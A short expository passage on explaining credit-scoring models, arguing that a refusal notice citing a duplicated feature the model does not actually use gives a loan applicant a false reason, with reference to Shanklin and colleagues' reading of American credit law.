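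Crediting a copy of a feature that the model doesn't use could mislead a refused loan applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that American credit law requires the reasons in a refusal notice to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. If the model ignores x2, a notice that lists x2 gives a false reason, even if x2 predicts refusals well.
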